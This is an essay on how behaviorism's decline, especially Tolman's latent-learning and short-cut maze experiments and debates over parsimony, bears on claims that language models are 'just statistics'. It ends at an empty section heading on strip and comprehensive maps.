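# Behaviorism's decline as a precedent for "just statistics" accounts of language models

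## Stimulus-response psychology and the claim that language models are just statistics

Behaviorism dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviorists wanted a science of behavior based on what an observer can record, and many explained what animals and people do by links between stimuli and responses that experience strengthens or weakens. From the late 1950s, behaviorism lost ground to cognitive psychology, which explains behavior by processes inside the head. Histories usually give much of the credit to the critics Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, and Noam Chomsky, who in 1959 published a long, hostile review of a behaviorist book about language.

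Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made that old quarrel relevant again. Some researchers hold a "just statistics" account, in which a model's abilities need no explanation beyond the statistical regularities it picked up from text. Like stimulus-response psychology, this account has to use a simple process to explain behavior that seems to go beyond anything in the training. Whether the parallel is a good one depends on the details of both accounts.

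### One rat and one bar

Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) describes the psychologist's standard experiment. A rat is in a box with a bar on one wall, and pressing the bar drops a food pellet into a tray. The rat soon presses the bar, eats the pellet, and from then on presses more often.

A *stimulus* is something in the animal's surroundings or body that affects what it does, such as a light or a smell. A *response* is a piece of behavior, here the bar press. *Reinforcement* is an event that follows a response and makes it more likely, and the pellet is the reinforcer. Skinner identified reinforcement by that effect, so a pellet that left the rate of pressing unchanged would not count as a reinforcer. To measure how strong the habit had become, he stopped the pellets and recorded how fast the rat kept pressing before it fell back to its original rate, a phase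 psychologists call extinction.

This is *operant conditioning*, in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal does it. If pellets come only while a light flashes, the rat comes to press only then, and Skinner called the light the "occasion" for pressing. If only long presses produce pellets, the rat's presses become longer. An experimenter can quickly build up elaborate behavior by raising the requirement in small steps.

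*Classical conditioning*, which goes back to Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, starts from a reflex. Food in the mouth makes a rat salivate without any training. If the pellet dispenser always clicks just before a pellet drops, the click alone eventually makes the rat salivate, although salivating does nothing to bring the food. The click may also become a reinforcer because it has so often gone with food. Like many behaviorists, Skinner used this idea to explain why people are drawn to money and approval. Extending ideas from the box to human society was typical of the program's ambition.

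On one theory, this training builds a *stimulus-response bond*, a link between the flashing light and the press. Each pellet strengthens the bond, so the next flash is more likely to set off a press. On this theory, the rat does not have to know that pressing brings food. Some theorists thought bonds were strengthened simply by how often the stimulus and response occurred together, while others credited the relief of a need such as hunger. The label "stimulus-response" fits Skinner less well than some of his colleagues, because he described stimuli as occasions for responses rather than triggers and avoided theorizing about what happens inside the animal.

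Both kinds of conditioning rest on *associationism*, the view that learning consists in forming and adjusting links between stimuli, ideas or responses through experience. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild traces it back at least to the British empiricists. His *The New Associationism* (2026) identifies two of its lasting commitments, that learning is gradual and that one or two basic processes explain it in every case. Edward Thorndike, an early American researcher on animal learning, thought he saw the same laws in every series of animal experiments and in the entire history of managing human affairs.

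### What Hull, Skinner, Tolman and Chomsky wanted to explain

Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted to derive the learned behavior of mammals from a small set of postulates about stimulus-response bonds. Skinner, at Harvard, wanted to predict and control behavior, including speech, from present stimulation and the history of reinforcement. Tolman, at Berkeley, wanted to make it possible to study an animal's purposes and knowledge by experiment, according to his collaborator Ritchie (1964) in *Edward Chace Tolman*. Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, wanted to explain what speakers know when they know a language, and he looked for much of the answer in the speaker's internal structure.

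According to *Edward Tolman*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, Hull and his allies posited unobserved stimuli inside the animal, such as those that come with hunger. Tolman also put something between the environment and the behavior, but he didn't think he had to describe it as more stimuli and responses. Both camps therefore agreed that something happens inside the rat but disagreed about what kind of thing it is.

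The extent of behaviorism's defeat is less settled than the textbooks suggest. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, says that Chomsky's review has almost the status of a creation myth in cognitive science. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (2024) calls Tolman's maze findings "a fatal blow to the central tenet of behaviourism", but the tenet it means is that experimental psychology cannot study cognitive states, not that stimulus-response bonds explain behavior. One could reject the first claim and keep the second, as Hull arguably did. Ritchie is milder, crediting Tolman with exposing the "essential vagueness" of the belief that every learned association is a stimulus-response connection. Showing that the belief is vague does not show that it is false. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes that Tolman's famous 1948 paper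 renounced behaviorism and blames the usual reading on hindsight.

The precedent therefore has to rest on the claim that stimulus-response explanations broke down when they had to account for behavior nobody had trained, rather than on the broader claim that behaviorism lost.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its *weight*, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights and the layout of the network determine the model's output for any input.

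The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Strawberry", for instance, may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". Its basic task is *next-token prediction*: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that might come next. In symbols, it computes

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

After "To be or not to", a good model gives a high probability to "be". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use this example, and it also shows how training works. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and computes a *loss*, a number that measures the error. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If "be" had probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it had 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. An algorithm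 then works out, for every weight, which way a tiny change would lower the loss, and changes it that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. Developers repeat this over a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the right answers.

Almost all current models are *transformers*, networks in which the representation of each token can draw on the other tokens in its context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model connect "it" with "class". The model cannot rely on a stored count for every context, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ contexts of only twenty tokens, and most stretches of text that long have never occurred before. For a new context, it has to calculate probabilities from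 its weights, whatever that calculation turns out to be. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

This first stage, *pretraining*, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *posttraining*, developers train it further on sample prompts with good answers, and then on people's rankings of alternative answers. Reinforcement learning is a growing part of this work. The model produces a whole answer or a long series of actions and receives a score, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. According to *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), xAI used half of Grok 4's training compute for reinforcement learning, and models trained this way develop sequences of actions that never appeared in their pretraining text. If so, "statistics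 learned from text" no longer covers everything that shaped the weights. However, reinforcement learning resembles Skinner's operant conditioning, in which reinforcement makes a behavior more likely.

Language models do resemble the rat in how they are trained. Rothschild treats next-token training as related to classical conditioning, since both build predictions from regularities in experience, and reinforcement learning as related to operant conditioning. But he limits the comparison to the *learning rule*, the procedure that changes the weights. The *learned mechanism*, the computation the finished network carries out when someone types a question, need not be associative. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else.

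### The precedent argument in steps

"Just statistics" claims vary in strength. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reports and rejects "a popular view among AI modelers" that these systems do nothing more than predict the next token. Millière and Buckner describe critics who attribute the models' successes to memorization and shallow pattern matching. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss the "etiological strategy", in which a critic points to the causal history of a model's behavior, especially its training, and concludes that talk of beliefs or understanding is unnecessary. They think this strategy is not conclusive.

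An opponent of the claim that language models are just statistics can appeal to the fate of stimulus-response psychology. The version of the argument below is a reconstruction, ordered so that each step can be checked. The heading after each premise shows where its evidence is discussed.

1. Stimulus-response accounts explained behavior by a simple process, the strengthening of links between stimuli and responses. (Test: "Why a simple mechanism can need a long theory".)
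2. These accounts failed when they had to cover novel behavior. Each new case called for an added clause, or for a term stretched beyond its definition, or for a term that would fit any outcome. (Test: "Tolman's maze experiments and the stimulus-response replies", "Chomsky's dilemma for Skinner" and "New sentences and the formal limits of stimulus-response chains".)
3. "Just statistics" accounts explain the abilities of language models by a similar process. (Test: "What 'just statistics' can mean, and whether Chomsky's dilemma applies".)
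4. Language models show novel behavior too. (Test: "Tests for internal maps in language models" and "How far training-text statistics predict new output".)
5. The stimulus-response accounts failed because a process of that kind cannot explain novel behavior, and not because of some defect peculiar to the versions of the time. (Test: "What associative learning achieved after behaviorism".)

Conclusion: there is reason to expect "just statistics" accounts to fail in the same way.

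People who draw the comparison in passing tend to leave out premise 5, but without it the other premises show only that one family of theories once had trouble. If Hull's bonds failed because they were too few, too shallow or tied to hunger and food, a richer associative theory might do better, and the precedent would count for little. Rothschild thinks that deep learning has all but destroyed the old argument that associative learning is too weak to explain human abilities. Even with premise 5, the argument supports only an expectation, because an explanation can resemble a failed one and still be true.

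In premise 4, novel behavior means correct behavior in a case that was not part of training and does not merely repeat a trained case. Millière and Buckner cite work in which models produced text absent from their training data, but new text is not enough, because a sentence can be new and wrong, or differ from a trained sentence only in its names. They also describe a more careful skeptic, who accepts that models produce new sentences but holds that they succeed only on tasks close to examples in the training data.

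Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) provide the right type of evidence in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, which borrows Tolman's term for an internal representation of an environment's layout. They gave models two relationships among three people or things and asked about a third that followed from them. Models with more than roughly ten billion weights answered reliably in most settings, and continued to do so when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This rules out answers that rely on familiar names, but a skeptic could still reply that family trees and age comparisons are common in any large body of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also connects Tolman's rats with the question of whether language models have internal models of the world, which it treats as contested.

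The same history is also used to support the opposite side. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, and again in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat (2024) regards language models as stimulus-response machines, with the context as stimulus and the next token as response. On his view, the critics of behaviorism were right that animal minds don't work this way, and language models lack what those critics found missing from stimulus-response theory.

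## Why a simple mechanism can need a long theory

Roitblat's picture of language models as stimulus-response machines is attractive partly because it assumes little, and stimulus-response psychology had the same attraction. But "simple" can mean two things here. *Simplicity of mechanism* is how elementary a process the theory puts inside the animal or machine. *Simplicity of theory* is how little someone must state to derive the observed behavior. Even if the process is very elementary, describing what it does in each case may take hundreds of separate statements.

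Psychologists who study animals have mostly worried about the mechanism. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan, a British pioneer of comparative psychology, proposed that psychologists should not explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one is enough, a rule now called Morgan's canon. For example, a dog that learns to open a latched gate need not understand latches, since it could have learned by trial and error. Morgan warned that the simplicity of an explanation "is no necessary criterion of its truth", though people often take the canon to be a plain preference for simplicity.

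### Two theories of a walk through town

A hypothetical town has 50 places in 5 rows of 10. Streets join each place to its immediate neighbors, with 45 links along the rows and 40 between them, 85 in all. A resident always finds her way, and there are two competing theories of how she does it.

According to the stimulus-response theory, she has a list of habits. Each habit links a stimulus (her location and her goal) to a response (her next turn). For example, when she is at the bakery and heading for the station, she turns left. This is a very simple mechanism.

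According to the map theory, she knows the 85 links and has one rule for finding routes. She gives the goal the number 0, its neighbors 1, their unnumbered neighbors 2, and so on until every place has a number. Then she keeps stepping to a neighbor with a lower number. This takes her much more work, because she may have to number the whole town before she sets off, and again for each new goal.

| Goals | Entries in the list | Links in the map |
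|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 85 |
| 2 | 98 | 85 |
| 10 | 490 | 85 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 85 |

If she only walks to the station, the list is the shorter theory. With two goals, the list has more entries than the map has links (85), but the map theory also has to include the route-finding rule. If that rule takes as much room as ten entries, the map theory is shorter once she has two goals. If it takes as much as fifty, the map theory is shorter once she has three. The list has the simpler mechanism however many goals she has, but its theory soon becomes the longer one.

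A behaviorist could fairly object that nobody has to write the list out, because the theory is just a short law of learning. Reward strengthens the turn that led to it, and the resident's past walks supply the entries. But then the theorist needs those walks to derive anything, and they must include a rewarded turn at every place for every goal. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick similarly observes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that explaining an animal's behavior by association can be less simple than the alternative if it requires more assumptions about what the animal has experienced.

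The map theory also has to make an assumption of this kind, that the resident has explored. If she has only followed her habitual routes to the station, she has used 49 links and may know nothing about the other 36. Still, a link explored once is useful for every goal, while an entry in the list is useful for one.

Suppose workmen close the street between two places, A and B. The map theorist deletes one link, and the same rule gives a new route to every goal. If she hears about the closure at home, she should plan around it before she reaches A. From A, the detour adds two links if the goal lies straight along the closed street, and none if it lies off to one side, because another route is equally short.

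The list theorist has to predict that she walks to A and turns toward the barrier. On average, about 29 of the 2,450 entries send her along any one link, so about 29 habits now fail, and she can replace them only one at a time. After some wasted trips to the station, she learns to turn north at A when heading there. The theory predicts that when she next heads for the market by way of A, she will turn toward the barrier again. Even the new habit may fail, since the old entry at the next place north may send her straight back to A. People might behave like this, and if they did, it would be evidence for the list theory.

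### Long, stretched and empty explanations

If she takes the detour on the first morning instead, the list theorist can save the theory in three ways, but each has a drawback.

An explanation becomes long when the theorist adds a clause for each new case, such as "at A, heading for the station, with the street to B closed, turn north." Every entry needs at least one such exception, for when its own street is closed, which doubles the list to 4,900 entries before counting cases where two streets are closed at once. The clauses may all be true, but the theorist writes each one after seeing the result, so it doesn't help predict what happens at the next closure.

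An explanation becomes *stretched* when the theorist widens a term beyond its defined meaning. "Response" was defined as a turn, but the theorist might now say that the learned response was "going to the station", which also covers the detour. Going to the station is not a particular movement, so the theorist needs a map to work out which turn counts as going there from A this morning. The theory has then adopted its rival's main assumption while keeping the word "response".

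An explanation becomes *empty* when one of its terms fits any outcome. The theorist says that the walker takes whichever turn has the strongest habit behind it, but judges a habit's strength only by the turn she takes. Whether she takes the detour or walks into the barrier, the theorist can say that the habit behind that choice was strongest. To avoid this, the theorist needs a separate measure of strength, such as the one Skinner got from the extinction phase.

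These failures stay hidden as long as theorists look only at trained cases. The list's entries come from the very walks it is supposed to explain, so it can hardly go wrong there, and the two theories can agree about every turn. No past walk covers a new case, so the theorist must either accept a wrong prediction or make one of the three repairs. Stimulus-response theorists faced this choice when Tolman's rats took short cuts that nobody had trained, and a table of word sequences has the same problem whenever a speaker says something new.

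### Parsimony in the study of animal minds

Morgan's canon takes no account of a theory's length. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober points out that it expresses a preference about the kinds of parameters in a model and ignores their number. It would favor a "lower" explanation with a very large number of adjustable parameters (quantities set from the data) over a "higher" one with a few. Sober thinks this is hard to justify.

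Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tended to go for food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but it showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In further experiments, its behavior also depended on whether the dominant had watched the experimenters put the food down.

Sober compares two models of these results. In the first, the subordinate forms beliefs about what the dominant has *seen*. This model needs two parameters, the probability of taking food that the dominant saw and the probability of taking food that it did not see. In the second, the subordinate has beliefs only about physical circumstances. This model needs six parameters, a pair of probabilities each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence. It can easily explain each experiment, but every new kind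 of experiment may add another pair.

Why should the number matter? A model with many parameters can fit the accidents of old data, which then spoil its predictions of new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict:

$$\text{score}(M) = \log \Pr[\text{data} \mid L(M)] - k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the model with its parameters set to fit the data as well as possible, and $k$ is the number of parameters. The six-parameter model pays four points more than its rival. With natural logarithms, it must make the data about 55 times as probable ($e^4$) to draw level. It may manage that. Sober claims only that the simpler model *may* get the better score, depending on the data, and that each increase in the gap raises the bar.

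He keeps part of Morgan's rule. If a theorist keeps the whole lower model and adds higher faculties without improving the fit, the lower model is better. But if a higher faculty lets the theorist drop enough lower parameters, parsimony favors the higher faculty.

The two kinds of simplicity can therefore rank theories in opposite orders. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* describes this possibility in general terms, with one theory that unifies two sets of observations through a complex process and a rival that uses two simpler processes but doesn't unify the observations. Behaviorist statements of the ideal contain the same tension. When two theories account for the same facts, Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, recommends the one that is briefer, refers to observables, has easily dispensable assumptions and is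 as general as possible. He complains that cognitive explanations often violate this principle. In the town, though, the list does better on observables but, after a goal or two, worse on brevity and generality.

Experiments, as well as parameter counts, can help us decide whether something like a map stands between stimulus and response. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober proposed an empirical test for such intervening variables and applied it to conditioning and to chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) describes a later version, in which chimpanzees can steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. If one belief about what a competitor notices guides both choices, then a chimpanzee that chooses well at the tunnel should be more likely to choose well at the trapdoor, even with the stimuli held fixed. If two separate habits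 guide the choices, then with the stimuli held fixed, success at one should not change the probability of success at the other.

The same reasoning applies to the closed street. If the resident navigates by a map, finding the barrier on the way to the station should also change her route to the market. If the list theory is right, the two habits should change independently.

Andrews doubts that the test can settle whether chimpanzees read minds. An animal that only tracks behavior could group hidden food, quiet doors and suppressed calls under one non-mental concept, such as whether a competitor will *detect* it. Its choices would then go together just as a mindreader's would, and its model would need no more parameters. This is a serious problem for showing that the unifying concept is about *minds*. It is less serious for the dispute between lists and maps, which is about whether anything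 unified intervenes, because a list theorist who posits a single inner variable that adjusts the routes to every goal has already accepted that something does.

### The case for trying simple mechanisms first

Background knowledge sometimes favors elementary mechanisms, and critics of Morgan's canon do not claim that such mechanisms make bad explanations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan's canon* notes that associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If a researcher knows that a species learns by association, it makes sense to rule out association before inferring something more sophisticated. Language models are similar, since nobody doubts that next-token training makes a model sensitive to which words tend to go together.

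Morgan also had an argument from evolution for his canon, which philosophers have generally considered fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, although defending the canon itself is not their main goal. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behavior, that behavior gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. The argument depends on natural selection, so applying it to an artificial network would require showing that training also adds a new faculty only if it brings a new advantage.

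Simple mechanisms sometimes explain far more than anyone expected. Scrub jays hide food and later look for whichever kind they are still hungry for, and many researchers took this as a sign that the birds relive past events. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, discusses two computer models that Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built in 2023. One stores a time-stamped list of past retrievals and consults it when the bird decides where to hide food. The other just raises the preference for a place after a successful retrieval and lowers it after a failure. Both accounted for the results of 28 experiments. The simpler model did not need a new clause for each experiment, and researchers took about two decades to come up with it.

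Voudouris concludes that thinking about simpler processes is a good way to come up with rival hypotheses but gives no grounds for choosing between them. He lists nine definitions of cognitive simplicity from the literature, several of which conflict. For example, associative learning is simple if "simple" means widespread among animals, but complex if it means needing little experience. He also reports the philosopher Irina Meketa's argument that it is circular to favor conditioning because it is widespread, since researchers often counted a behavior as conditioning only after preferring that explanation by default.

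*Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* (Dacey, 2018) describes two replacements that philosophers have suggested for a general rule. Researchers could pick a starting hypothesis case by case, or they could drop the idea of a default. Fitzpatrick prefers to drop it. Under his principle, evidentialism, nobody should endorse an explanation unless the evidence favors it over its rivals, higher or lower. He accepts that background facts can favor a lower explanation. For example, he thinks that monitoring one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's brain. But he also cites Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to establish that honeybees tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that the bees followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had accepted it, the dance language might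 have gone undiscovered.

### When the long table is the truth

A shorter theory is better supported only if other things are equal, and sometimes they are not. Suppose the council puts a signpost at each of the 50 places, with 49 arrows on it, one for each other place. A visitor who knows nothing about the town can now reach any goal by following the arrows. The map theory predicts her walks perfectly and is much shorter than a list of the arrows, but it is wrong about how she finds her way. She is guided by the signs, which amount to a table of 2,450 entries. If workmen close a street and nobody changes the signs, she follows an arrow to the barrier.

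Sober's framework allows for this. Akaike's score estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober notes that we can sometimes expect a model known to be false to predict better than a true one. So a good score for the map theory is a reason to use it for predicting ordinary walks. Finding out whether the visitor has a map requires seeing what the visitor does when a street is closed. The same caution applies to the lists of rules that researchers fit to language models, since a list can match a model's output without being what the model uses.

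A table may also have no shorter equivalent. The resident's list of 2,450 turns can be compressed because every turn follows from 85 links and a rule. If someone had chosen each turn at random, no rule would reproduce them in less space, and the long list would be the best theory available. A theory's length also depends partly on its vocabulary. A language with a word for "complete grid" can describe the whole map in a few words, while one that names each street separately needs 85 entries.

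## Tolman's maze experiments and the stimulus-response replies

In Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley, rats learned a route to food, then the experimenters changed something so that the rats faced a situation they had never practised. Tolman reviewed these studies in a 1947 lecture, published the next year as *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. He wrote that the stimulus-response view treats the brain like an old telephone exchange, connecting incoming calls from the senses to the muscles. He thought the brain was more like a map control room, which works incoming signals into a rough map of the surroundings before any response goes out.

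### Rats that learned a maze before there was food in it

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, who did his doctorate under Tolman, ran three groups of rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. At each one, a rat could go forward or enter a blind alley, which counted as an error. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third, and the last from the seventh. Until a late group's food was moved to the maze, Blodgett fed those rats in their home cages about two hours after each run.

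The late groups hardly improved while the end box was empty, but their errors dropped sharply within a day or so of finding food there. Blodgett called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that doesn't show in behavior until the animal has a use for it.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group always found food, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along.

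Tolman and Honzik's result was hard to reconcile with Hull's theory, in which relieving a need strengthens a habit. According to *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), habits in that theory grow over many pairings. A rat that has found food once should therefore have only as much habit strength as one feeding produces, but the rats in the experiment behaved as if they had been fed eleven times.

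Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning came from Iowa, where Hull's ally Kenneth Spence worked with Ronald Lippitt. Their maze was a simple Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats ate and drank their fill before each session, and after each run the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats. Each rat had four runs a day for a week, two to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial after that, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse.

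Spence and Lippitt's result is harder to explain by habit than Blodgett's. Blodgett's rats had practised the correct turns, so they might have had habits too weak to show. Spence and Lippitt's rats had practised both turns equally, with the same mild reward for each, so training gave them no stronger habit for one side. Yet the two groups went different ways.

### Rewards that nobody had counted

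Stimulus-response theorists could reply that the rats had been rewarded after all, because exploring is itself rewarding. Rats have an exploratory drive, on this view, and walking through a new maze satisfies it. The danger is that the term becomes empty. If the only evidence for the drive is that rats learned without food, then it explains any such learning automatically. (Chomsky would make a similar complaint about Skinner's use of "reinforcement", with latent learning as one of his examples.)

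But the drive did lead to a new prediction, that an animal should learn a response when the only reward is a chance to explore, and experiments confirmed it. In 1954 K. C. Montgomery gave rats a choice between an arm that led nowhere and one that opened into a large maze, and they learned to choose the maze. Robert Butler's monkeys learned to tell colors apart when a correct choice let them look out of a window. The drive is real, but it leaves most of Blodgett's result unexplained, because rats can explore the blind alleys too. Exploration should therefore strengthen wrong turns along with right ones, and the drive gives no reason for errors to drop suddenly when food appears.

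A better reply started from the fact that Tolman and Honzik's rats that found no food in the maze still made slightly fewer errors over the days, which suggests that something else was rewarding them. The obvious candidate is being lifted out of the maze at the end of each trial, with a meal in the home cage later. Rats that avoided blind alleys got out sooner.

If this is right, how unrewarded trials end should affect what rats learn from them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes Karn and Munn's comparison of five groups. Some rats only got used to confinement. Others explored the maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later be. The kind of exposure significantly affected later learning. That fits the idea of a small hidden reward, but a rat with a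 map would also benefit from having visited the right place, so the test didn't separate the two theories.

It also had to explain why one meal released so much improvement. Hull had already allowed that performance depends on drive as well as habit, and in *A Behavior System* (1952) he gave the size of the reward a separate role. In simplified form,

$$E = D \times K \times H,$$

where $E$ is the tendency to make a response, $D$ is drive, $K$ is the incentive (how much reward the animal has been getting), and $H$ is habit strength. Habit now grew with every rewarded trial, however small the reward. The size of the reward affected only $K$.

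Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after ten days without a food reward the rat's habit of taking the correct alley has a strength of 0.6 and its habit of entering the blind alley has a strength of 0.4. Let drive be 1 throughout. With almost no incentive, say $K = 0.1$, the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.04. Hull also assumed that tendencies fluctuate from moment to moment. If the difference between them fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rat goes wrong about 42 percent of the time, which makes about six errors at fourteen choice points. When the rat finds food, $K$ rises to 1 but the habits stay the same. The tendencies become 0.6 and 0.4, the rat goes wrong about 2 percent of the time, and the expected number of errors falls to about 0.3.

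This is a substantive explanation of the sudden drop, because each quantity has a defined role and the formula could be wrong. But Hull added the separate incentive after the results were in. He also conceded much of Tolman's point that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned more than whether it learns. Hull's side still held that what the rat learns is a habit.

Explaining Spence and Lippitt's own result required another concept, the *anticipatory goal response*. Eating involves small responses such as salivating and chewing, and parts of these can occur before there is any food. In the Y-maze, a rat that reached the food in the left arm would make them slightly even when full. The sights and smells of that arm would then come to produce them through classical conditioning. These responses cause sensations that can act as stimuli for running. When the rat is hungry, the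 left arm sets off stronger anticipatory eating, and the rat goes left. When it is thirsty, anticipatory drinking has the same effect on the right.

An anticipatory eating response differs from an expectation of food if it can be recorded. Salivation can be measured, and the theory made the new prediction that it would come before the learned action and rise and fall with it. Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed such recordings in 1967 and found no dependable relation of that kind. Theorists could still appeal to anticipatory responses too slight to record, but this stretched the explanation, because "response" no longer meant something an observer can see.

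Tolman's theory also faced contrary evidence. In 1946 Spence and Lippitt published a variant in which the rats were thirsty during training, with water on one side and food on the other. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water. They had passed the food repeatedly and apparently not learned where it was. Tolman could reply that strong needs narrow what an animal learns, and he did list excessive motivation among the causes of narrow maps. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it protected his theory from a contrary result, just as the incentive term had protected Hull's.

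Latent learning can also come from a mechanism that is neither a habit nor a layout. The 2026 paper on latent learning uses a model called the *successor representation*. For each place $s$, the animal stores how often it can expect to visit every other place $s'$ soon afterwards:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

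Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less, $R(s')$ is the reward at $s'$, and $V(s)$ is the value of being at $s$. The animal can learn $M$ by walking around an empty maze. When food appears, $M$ stays the same but $R$ changes, which changes the values of all the places. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a place three steps before the food is worth about 0.73 of the reward. Entering a blind alley that adds two steps lowers that to about 0.59, so the rat now has a reason to avoid it.

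An animal can learn $M$ by a simple error-correcting rule, which makes the model a descendant of associationism. $M$ records where the animal's own walks tended to lead, so it becomes outdated if somebody blocks a corridor. A rat that relied only on $M$ would show latent learning but fail to find a detour.

### What textbooks get wrong about latent learning

Behaviorists disagreed about whether learning requires reinforcement. In 1943 Hull held roughly that it does, but John Watson, who founded the movement, and Edwin Guthrie were among those who thought pairing alone was enough, without reinforcement. Latent learning without food therefore did not contradict that part of their view. Introductory textbooks often say that behaviorists held reinforcement to be necessary and that Tolman and Honzik refuted them. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive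 Revolution*, complains that such books present only the most extreme behaviorist positions and leave out the neobehaviorists, the later generation that included Hull and Tolman.

Tolman and Honzik's result is also narrower than the usual summary suggests. They kept food out of the maze for ten days, but this did not necessarily remove every reward, and the rats without food there still improved somewhat. The experiment also did not test whether the rats had formed a map, because on the twelfth day they ran the same corridors as before with fewer mistakes.

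### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) began *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* by re-examining Tolman's claim that rats come to "expect" food at a place. As he had been using the word, they admitted, "this rat expects food at location L" seemed to mean that if the rat is hungry, has been trained on a path and is now on that path, it will run down it. A stimulus-response theorist would say the same about a habit, so on this definition, they wrote, the differences between the two theories were "purely terminological".

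They therefore changed the definition. Under the new one, a rat expects food at L if, when it is hungry and the trained path is blocked, it takes whichever new path points directly to L. This definition does not refer to anything inside the rat, but it makes the two theories predict different behavior, since a rat with only a habit would have no reason to prefer the direct path. An experiment can settle whether any rat meets the definition.

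The experiment used 56 female rats. In the training maze, a rat crossed a round table three feet wide, went through a walled alley, turned left, right and right again, and ran down a five-foot path to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt bulb behind the food box, which shone mostly down that last path. By the end of the fourth day, each rat had made five full runs.

On the fifth day, the experimenters blocked the alley and replaced the rest of the route with eighteen new paths that fanned out from the table, 10 degrees apart. Twelve were six feet long, and the six on the far left were two feet long because the room was too small. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Paths 9 and 10 were closest to the blocked alley.

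The rats went into the alley, came back, and explored for about three and a half minutes on average. A choice counted only when a rat ran to the end of a long path. Of the 56 rats, 53 made a choice.

| Path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share (%) | 17 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

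Path 6 attracted 19 rats, whereas random choice would have put four or five on each path. Only five rats took the two paths beside the old route, which they might have chosen out of a habit of leaving the table in a certain direction. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, independently of the route they had been taking to it.

They compared the rat to a person who reads "There is bread in the kitchen" and believes it. That belief can lead to different movements depending on where the person is standing, and if the usual corridor is blocked, the person takes another. If the sign had merely triggered a set of practised routes, it would be useless once all of them were closed.

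But 34 of the 53 rats did not take the short cut, so by the new definition they did not expect food at the goal. Tolman and colleagues suggested that these rats needed more training. Saying that a rat took the short cut *because* it expected food at L is also somewhat circular if expecting food at L just means taking the short cut. The definition labels what the other 19 rats did, but explaining why they did it requires a fuller account of what they had learned.

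### Strip maps and comprehensive maps

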